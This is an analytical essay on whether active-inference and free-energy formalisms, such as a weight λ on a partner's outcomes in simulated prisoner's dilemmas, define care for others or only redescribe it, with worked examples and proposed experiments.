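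Considering more of the future helps if the user prefers to be healthy later. Many do, but the agent then has to decide which of their preferences to serve. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who comes home exhausted from work and sees the exhaustion as proof of being a hard worker. The exhaustion means high free energy at the level of the body but supports the person's self-worth at a higher level. A helper told to lower this person's free energy, without being told at which level, could either send them home early or give them more work.

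### The dark room

The most extreme way to shrink someone's world would be to shut her in an empty, dark room. Critics of the free energy principle have long asked why people don't do this to themselves, since living things that minimise surprise should find a dark room, where nothing happens, and stay there. Lundh notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the objection in his most recent book.

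*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a debate between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma for the free-energy principle. If surprise depends only on how much an agent's sensations vary, the principle has content but predicts very stupid behaviour. If surprise depends on whatever model the agent happens to have, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the principle seems true by definition.

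Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. An agent that expects a rich, stimulating environment will find a dark room surprising and leave as soon as it can. Some animals evolved to live in caves, and a dark room suits them. In the café example, the room's sensations have zero entropy, because she is certain never to see a café there. But relative to her preferences, each visit has a surprise of $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.303 nats.

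This explains why people avoid dark rooms, but *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that why they actively explore is a separate question. The second part of the standard reply answers it with the information term in expected free energy. An agent can learn nothing from an empty room, so if it has something left to learn, it has a reason to leave even without strong preferences. Once it has learned everything it can, only its preferences keep it out of the room.

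The reply answers the original objection well, but it doesn't show that an agent with low free energy is doing well. Thornton imagines several robots built to film football matches, each calculating surprise differently. One assigns a low probability to large patches of plain colour. It wanders off and finds a tartan flag in a back room, which is the least surprising sight it could find. By its own model it is in the ideal place to live, but it isn't filming the match. Clark responds that selection would favour robots whose measure of surprise suits their job. That may be so, but then selection, or whoever set the job, makes the measure suitable.

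### Choosing a room for someone else

The reply still partly works when one agent chooses the room for another. A carer who goes by the person's present preferences will score the dark room at 2.303 nats and the café at 0.105, and will take her to the café. This holds as long as the carer knows those preferences and they stay fixed.

However, someone may lose protections when a carer chooses her room for her. Friston's dissatisfied agent can leave only if the door is unlocked. An animal that picks a bad room goes hungry, so evolution tends to remove animals that prefer such rooms, but a carer who picks a bad room for someone else does not go hungry. A carer who counts only the other person's average cost, as Albarracin and colleagues' agents do for their partners, also loses half of the standard reply.

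Her preferences may also change while she is in the room. Suppose that they follow her experience and that she starts with ten remembered outings, nine to the café and one elsewhere. After $n$ days in the room, the surprise of another day there is

$$-\ln\frac{1+n}{10+n}$$

This is 2.303 nats on the first day, 0.598 after ten days and 0.105 after eighty, when the room scores as well as the café did at the start. Friston lists changing the model as one way to reduce surprise, alongside acting and revising predictions. He has evolution and development in mind, but long confinement might change the model too. A carer who looked far enough ahead and used her later preferences could conclude that the room was worth a few bad months. Scoring by her original preferences would prevent this, but it would bring the problems described above.

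A milder version of this problem can arise without locking anyone in. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* describes "ambient smart environments" that act before their occupant does, for instance by adjusting the thermostat. Murray-Smith and colleagues suggest that an active-inference computer might control heating and lighting for a user, though they haven't built such a system. If a house always kept to the temperature its occupant was used to, she would never find out that she slept better in a colder room, and the house would collect only evidence that its setting was right. Many people would still be happy to have such a house. Someone with a migraine may even want a dark room, and a carer who refused to provide one because people generally dislike dark rooms would be making the opposite mistake.

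### Feeling better as error falls

Some researchers think that what matters for how people feel is not the level of free energy but how it changes. Joffily and Coricelli define valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an emotional state, as the rate at which free energy falls:

$$\text{valence}(t) = -\frac{dF}{dt}$$

The paper distinguishes emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. An agent is hopeful when free energy is falling faster and faster, and happy when the fall is slowing. It is fearful when free energy is rising faster and faster, and unhappy when the rise is slowing. These are definitions. The simulations test whether valence could usefully control how fast an agent learns, not whether people feel this way.

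If free energy is constant, valence is neutral, whether the level is high or low. That is hard to believe of someone in constant pain. Kiverstein and Miller (2023), in *Playfulness and the meaningful life*, use a version that may handle this better, in which people feel good when they reduce error faster than they expected and bad when they reduce it more slowly. A patient who expects the pain to ease will feel bad when it doesn't. But a patient who has stopped expecting relief should feel neutral, which is the problem of adaptive preferences again. This version also explains why relief can bring little pleasure when people fully expect it. *Learning to attenuate myself* gives the example of scratching an itch.

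*The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being* (Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein, 2021) applies the same idea to both momentary happiness and longer-term well-being. Kiverstein and Miller argue that someone who can't tolerate uncertainty will retreat from volatile situations, explore less and become rigid, and so cope worse when the world changes. Playful people instead look for errors they are only just able to resolve. If so, a carer who removed every surprise from someone's life would make her worse off in the long run, and she might enjoy finding the café by herself. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* (Mauro, 2026) similarly describes a model in which people feel good when they learn a moderate amount from events and bad when they learn too little or too much.

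Experiments support part of this. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* reports that people's happiness during a gambling task depended on their recent expectations and how outcomes compared with those expectations, not on how much they had earned. A replication with 18,420 participants found the same pattern. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the size of a reward from its probability and found that happiness followed errors about the probability, the errors that helped people learn.

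However, the prediction errors in these gambling tasks can be positive or negative. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* explains that an unexpected reward is good news and a missing one is bad news, whereas in perception tasks successful prediction is associated with feeling good. Free energy rises with any unexpected observation unless the agent's preferences change this. The gambling results therefore fit the claim that people enjoy doing better than expected, but they don't show that people enjoy falling free energy.

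Nor would a helper clearly do better by targeting the rate. If it adds up Joffily and Coricelli's valence from time 0 to time $T$, the total is

$$\int_0^T -\frac{dF}{dt}\,dt = F(0) - F(T)$$

If a helper tries to maximise the total fall in someone's free energy, the rises and falls along the way cancel, so it gains nothing by frightening her and then comforting her. But since it can't change her starting free energy, $F(0)$, this is the same as minimising her free energy at the end. If it counts only the pleasant periods, when her free energy is falling, it does have a reason to frighten her first. In Kiverstein and Miller's version, it could make her happier by lowering her expectations, perhaps by telling her that the café is probably full.

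There is also reason to doubt that the rate of error reduction is all that matters. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, if people's happiness faded once they could predict their good fortune, lasting advantages such as wealth would make no difference, yet studies usually find that rich people are happier than poor people. Kiverstein and Miller treat progress in reducing error as only one factor in a good life, and they don't commit to a full account of what makes a life go well.

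### Whose free energy counts

All these proposals require an agent that already knows whom to help, but there are far too many candidates under the free energy principle. In his 2019 monograph, Friston imagines zooming in from a solar system to a planet, a city, a commuter's brain and a single cell, with a Markov blanket at each step. He writes that no scale is privileged except the one that "matters" for the thing in question, and he explains mattering in terms of the thing's dynamics, not its moral importance.

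If everything with a free energy counted equally, a doctor would have to weigh a patient against the bacteria infecting her. Dividing λ equally among the patient and a million bacteria would give the patient almost no weight. The doctor would also have to decide whether to count the patient's cells separately from the patient. The cells' interests can conflict with the patient's, since a body stays healthy partly by killing damaged cells.

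The same question applies to groups. A company might keep its affairs very predictable by working its staff to exhaustion, so a helper that lowered the company's free energy could make every employee worse off. A company's welfare seems to be just the welfare of its members, and if so, the company's own free energy doesn't measure anyone's good.

Looking at falls in free energy instead of its level doesn't shorten the list of who counts. If a bacterium has a free energy, then its free energy falls when it finds sugar, and by Joffily and Coricelli's definition that moment has positive valence. Smith and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because even very simple organisms can be described as minimising variational free energy, while people's reports of well-being depend on abstract beliefs about themselves. But requiring such beliefs for someone to count would exclude babies.

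Consciousness is a more plausible test. Deane argues that consciousness depends on "subjective valuation", a deep inference that an agent makes within its model of itself. If he is right, and if only conscious beings have a welfare, then most things with a free energy have no welfare, probably including bacteria and companies. Both conditions are controversial, and neither follows from the free energy principle. A designer who writes $G_{\text{other}}$ into an agent's objective has to decide who the others are before the agent can calculate that term.

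## Do these formalisms define care or only redescribe it?

Suppose a designer decides who counts and writes their outcomes into an agent's objective, and the agent then helps them. The formula might explain why, or it might only restate that the agent helps.

An operational definition specifies what a researcher would measure or change to find out whether something is present, and how much. A definition of care should pass three tests. The independence test is whether a researcher can measure or set the quantity separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The intervention test is whether changing the quantity changes behaviour as predicted. The rival test is whether other accounts of the same behaviour predict something different. Hunger passes all three as an explanation of eating. A researcher can set it by withholding food for a known number of hours, people generally eat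 more after a longer fast, and someone who ate only out of politeness would not eat more.

### Four candidates

The formalism for predicting others passes the tests as a definition of prediction. A researcher can score an agent's forecasts without looking at what it does with them. In one test by Albarracin and colleagues, an agent with λ = 0.6 forecast the moves of a constant defector with a Brier score (the mean squared error of its forecasts) of 0.001, where 0 is perfect. Forecasts also change behaviour, as when simulated agents avoid a collision, but they don't make it more caring. Pairs of agents with the same forecasting ability and no weight on each other's outcomes defected together in 96% of rounds.

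The formalism also defines shared goals rather than only redescribing them. In *Interactive inference*, the researchers could set each agent's belief about the joint goal, and agents that couldn't infer the goal from each other's positions did much worse. The account also predicts the leader's detour, which an agent that only wanted to reach the red button by itself would have no reason to make. But to care about the follower, the leader would have to respond to something that matters to the follower and makes no difference to the task. Suppose every step tires the follower, and the leader could spare it three steps without affecting whether they both reach the button. A leader with only the joint goal would have no reason to spare it those steps.

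The weight λ looks more promising because it refers directly to the other's outcomes. The designers can set it to any value in a simulation, and raising it from 0 to 0.6 turned defectors into cooperators, as the choice rule implies.

The independence test is harder to apply when nobody has set λ, as with a person or a trained neural network. A researcher has to infer λ from choices, and different values can produce the same choices. Albarracin and colleagues ran agents under their usual payoffs and under a milder set, in which a lone defector gets 4, mutual cooperators 3, mutual defectors 2 and a lone cooperator 1. When the agents used a fixed model of their partner, pairs with λ = 0.3 under the usual payoffs and pairs with λ = 0.5 under the milder ones had identical rates of mutual cooperation: 78%, 66%, 60% and 56% when planning one, two, three and four rounds ahead. The table shows how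 many weighted points cooperation gains over defection in a single round.

| Predicted chance that the partner cooperates | λ = 0.3, usual payoffs | λ = 0.5, milder payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The fixed-model agents behaved as though they expected defection almost every time, and in that case the two gains are equal. An observer who didn't know how the agents valued the outcomes couldn't tell which pair cared more. Introducing a partner that reliably cooperates would let the observer tell the pairs apart. Albarracin and colleagues report that the equivalence disappeared once the agents inferred how much their partner cared.

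A researcher therefore needs at least two tasks, one to estimate λ and another to test the estimate. Suppose a woman is equally likely to help or not when helping takes 2 points from her and gives someone else 3. Her λ is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. The formula predicts that she will be just as undecided about giving up 20 points to give someone else 30. If she refuses outright, no constant λ describes her. Saying that she has a constant λ does more than redescribe her behaviour, because her choices could show it to be false.

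How well the rival test works depends on the situation. For example, the prisoner's dilemma barely distinguishes selfishness from spite. Pairs of agents that counted each other's losses as gains both defected in 100% of rounds, and selfish pairs did so in 99.9%. A better test would let the agent give up some of its own payoff to harm its partner, which only a spiteful agent would do.

Homeostatic coupling does best on independence, because a researcher can measure a bodily deficit such as low energy without observing any choice. It also passes the intervention test, since Yoshida and Man's agents learned to help only when the researchers added the partner's drive to the agents' own. But the formula adds a weighted drive much as λ adds a weighted score, so the two accounts predict mostly the same behaviour.

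Coupling a helper to its partner would differ from simply giving weight to the partner's outcomes if the coupling ran through the helper's body. Seeing a hungry partner would then change something measurable in the helper, perhaps its heart rate or its own sense of hunger. A drug that blocked this change should reduce helping, even if the helper could still see that its partner was hungry. If the helper only gives weight to the partner's outcomes, the drug should make no difference.

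### The case for redescription

Active inference puts very few limits on what an agent may prefer. Suppose each action leads with certainty to a different outcome, $o_a$, which the agent observes without error. Ambiguity is then zero, and the risk of an action is $-\ln P(o_a)$. At a precision of $\gamma = 1$, the softmax gives

$$Q(a) = P(o_a)$$

A modeller can take any record of choices, copy the frequencies into the preferences and get a perfect fit. A landlord who repairs his tenants' heating 30% of the time is modelled as an agent with a 0.3 preference for repaired heating. The same method would fit a saint or a torturer just as well. The model adds to the record only if it predicts choices that the modeller didn't use to build it.

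*The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) discusses a more general result, the complete class theorem. Under certain assumptions, any decision procedure that minimises some loss is also optimal for a Bayesian agent with some set of prior beliefs. We therefore learn little about a helper by showing that we can describe it as a Bayesian agent.

Andrews concludes that the free energy principle has no empirical content and that it is a mistake to ask whether it is true, but doesn't consider this a flaw. On this view, the principle is a mathematical structure, which gets its content from a construal that connects its symbols to something in the world. The structure and construal together make a model, which scientists have to check against experiments. Andrews's example is a set of equations that Alfred Lotka proposed in 1910 for chemical reactions. In 1926, Vito Volterra used formally equivalent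 equations to explain why predatory fish flourished in the Adriatic when fishing almost stopped during the First World War.

The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* also calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, but notes that the same is true of any proven mathematical theorem. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) defends the principle against the charge that its users confuse models with what they model. The status of the principle doesn't settle the status of λ, which belongs to particular models.

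Andrews's distinction does matter for λ, however, because the formula can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which each keeps 40% of her own winnings and gives the other 60%. Each then makes the same choices as an agent with λ = 0.6, even if the players detest each other. The equation doesn't determine whether λ stands for concern or for a contract, but an experimenter could find out by cancelling the contract and seeing whether the players' choices change.

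The formula is also familiar from game theory. In the version for the prisoner's dilemma, $G_{\text{self}}$ and $G_{\text{other}}$ are expected payoffs with the sign reversed, so minimising their weighted sum is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the two payoffs, as in the models that Apt and Schäfer reviewed. Albarracin and colleagues compare λ to earlier game-theoretic work, citing 1993 papers by Orbell and Dawes and by Rabin. Apart from the bonus for learning about the partner, replacing "expected free energy" with "expected utility" throughout this version would not change any choices.

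The equivalence with utility doesn't hold for every form of expected free energy. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, convert a reward $R$ for each state into preferences:

$$P(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}$$

The larger β is, the more sharply the agent prefers the most rewarding states. They prove that as β grows without limit, the sequences of actions with the lowest expected free energy also have the highest expected reward. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and infers hidden states exactly. If several sequences are equally rewarding, the agent picks one that keeps a wide range of future states possible and makes its observations informative.

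Whether active inference maximises reward also depends on the planning method. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard scheme is sure to do so only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive scheme, which works out the best next action after each possible outcome, can do so over any finite number of steps.

If $R$ is a weighted sum of two agents' payoffs, the proof covers concern for others too. Tschantz and colleagues convert rewards more directly, by treating the reward signal as an extra kind of observation that the agent prefers to receive. A designer could add a partner's reward in the same way. But Kiefer points out that without the preference term, expected free energy reduces to information gain. An active inference agent is therefore curious by default, but it is concerned for others only if whoever writes its preferences includes that concern.

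A related doubt is whether the framework can account for wanting anything, let alone another's good. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, accept that minimising the mismatch between expectations and reality could unify cognitive science with the natural sciences, but they think it could leave key elements of cognition and behaviour unexplained. *Beyond desire?* defends the framework by treating desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape what the brain predicts.

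If desires are a kind of belief, an agent's care for a warden might consist in an expectation that he will be warm, which persists despite evidence that he is cold. An experimenter can test for this by observing the agent after ten cold nights. If it was only forecasting his warmth, it should become less confident that he will be warm, but if it cares, it should keep the same expectation and keep going out for wood. Desires can therefore be tested for even if they are called beliefs, but this account doesn't explain why the agent has this expectation about the warden and not about someone else.

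### The common currency

Albarracin and colleagues accept part of the argument. They say that any architecture that separates modeling the partner from weighting the partner's outcomes should show the same split between prediction and concern. They mention related results from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a human reward function that it shares by definition. In their view, active inference contributes a common scale for welfare, preferences and information, and derives both the exploration bonus and the concern for the partner from one objective.

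This is right about the exploration bonus, which follows from the definition of expected free energy. But concern for others doesn't follow from it, because an agent's own expected free energy doesn't require a term for anyone else's. So λ and $G_{\text{other}}$ are separate design choices here too.

Having common units also doesn't determine how much information is worth. In these simulations, the designers chose to count one point the same as one nat of information. Doubling every payoff would have halved the relative importance of information, just as doubling both weights would. A designer who picks a weight for an exploration bonus makes the same choice more openly.

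The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the information term. Agents that infer their partner's traits have better forecasts than those that don't, and they also receive the information bonus. With a partner at λ = 0.7, the largest gain from inference was at λ = 0.4, where mutual cooperation rose from 46.9% to 52.8%. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the forecasts and how much from the bonus. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that they would need an ablation that removes only the information term.

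The ablation may show very little in this game. Both players move at the same time, so the partner's current move can't depend on the agent's. That move is equally informative about the partner whether the agent cooperates or defects, so the information bonus is the same for both options and doesn't affect the agent's choice. The bonus could matter only if the agent considers how its move will affect later replies.

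The published results for selfish agents fit this. Under the choice rule without an information term, two selfish agents that correctly expect defection should both defect in 96.4% of rounds at $\gamma = 4$. The pairs that received the bonus both defected in 96%.

A better test would penalise the agent for finding out what its partner wants. Suppose it thinks a person is equally likely to want the café or the bookshop, and asking her carries a penalty of 0.3 nats but provides 0.69 nats of information. If the bonus covers her preferences, the agent will favour asking at any λ, even at λ = 0 or when it can do nothing for her. Without the bonus, it will favour asking only if the answer would improve its next action enough to outweigh the penalty. Comparing the two agents would show what the information term contributes, but asking wouldn't by itself be a sign of concern, since a selfish agent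 with the bonus would ask too.

### Is the agent only helping itself?

A critic could accept that λ is measurable and still deny that it has anything to do with care. The agent always favours the action that lowers its own score, so if helping lowers that score, the critic would say the agent is helping for its own sake. This is the old argument for psychological egoism applied to a program. Psychological egoism holds that people who help others are really satisfying their own desires.

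The argument depends on an ambiguity in "its own score". The agent calculates the score and acts on it, but the score need not measure how well things go for the agent. At λ = 1, it consists entirely of the partner's expected payoff. If that agent is still selfish, then so is every possible agent, because each must act on its own evaluation of something, and "selfish" would no longer distinguish someone who gives away a coat from someone who steals one.

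A low score also doesn't have to be a pleasure that the agent secretly pursues. Da Costa and colleagues note that "surprise" in their formulas doesn't imply that the agent feels surprised.

A more serious version of the objection is that the agent may care about its evidence that the warden is well rather than about the warden. Suppose the warden is in another valley and prefers being warm to being cold by 0.9 to 0.1. The agent knows before it chooses that if it sends him wood, he will certainly be warm, but it will receive a false report that he is cold. It also knows that if it keeps the wood, he will be cold, but it will receive a false report that he is warm.

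| What the agent scores for the warden, in nats | Send the wood | Keep the wood |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he is warm | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| What the report says | 2.303 | 0.105 |

In both rows the agent minimises expected free energy with the same preferences, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that scores the warden's actual warmth will send the wood, while one that scores the reports will keep it. As long as the reports were accurate, the two agents would look equally devoted. The choice between preferences over hidden states and preferences over observations therefore determines whom the agent is trying to satisfy.

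The prisoner's dilemma experiments can't distinguish these two agents, because the players see every outcome without error. A test needs a situation in which the other's actual welfare can differ from what the agent will observe. People are regularly in such situations, for example when they leave money in a will and expect never to see the result.

### What would a distinctive prediction look like?

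Weighted utility is the rival account that is hardest to distinguish from λ, so the most useful test would be a case where full expected free energy and weighted utility give different predictions, as they do for gambles. Suppose a guest prefers tea to coffee by 0.8 to 0.2. The agent can bring her tea or use a machine that makes tea with probability 0.8 and coffee otherwise.

| For the guest, in nats | Bring tea | Use the machine |
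|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| Risk | 0.223 | 0 |

An agent that weighs the guest's average cost will favour bringing tea at any λ above zero. An agent that weighs her risk will favour the machine, because the machine matches her preference distribution exactly. At λ = 0.5, this second agent would accept a loss of up to 0.223 nats to use the machine. The guest is having only one cup, so the agent can't be choosing the machine to give her variety over the week.

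This prediction is odd enough that it would be informative if it came true. But if the agent brought tea instead, a modeller could save the theory by claiming that the guest's preference was really 0.999 for tea, which makes risk and average cost almost agree. The experimenter therefore has to measure the guest's preferences first, perhaps by letting her choose for herself among machines with different probabilities of making tea. If she always picks the machine most likely to make tea, her preferences are as sharp as in the limit that Da Costa and colleagues studied, and this experiment can't distinguish the two accounts.

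The accounts also differ in how they treat information that nobody can use. An agent that weighs the guest's whole expected free energy may send her to the more informative hut even if she is leaving in the morning, whereas an agent that maximises weighted utility values her learning only if it could improve a later choice.

Da Costa and colleagues recommend comparing how well reward maximisation, expected free energy and other objectives fit data on people's choices. They cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open, but point out that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run. Exploration is therefore evidence for expected free energy only when the information has no later use. Researchers could make the same comparison with choices people make for someone else, using gambles and useless information to tell the accounts apart. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma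 experiments would bring the tea and ignore what the guest might learn, because its $G_{\text{other}}$ contains only her expected payoff.
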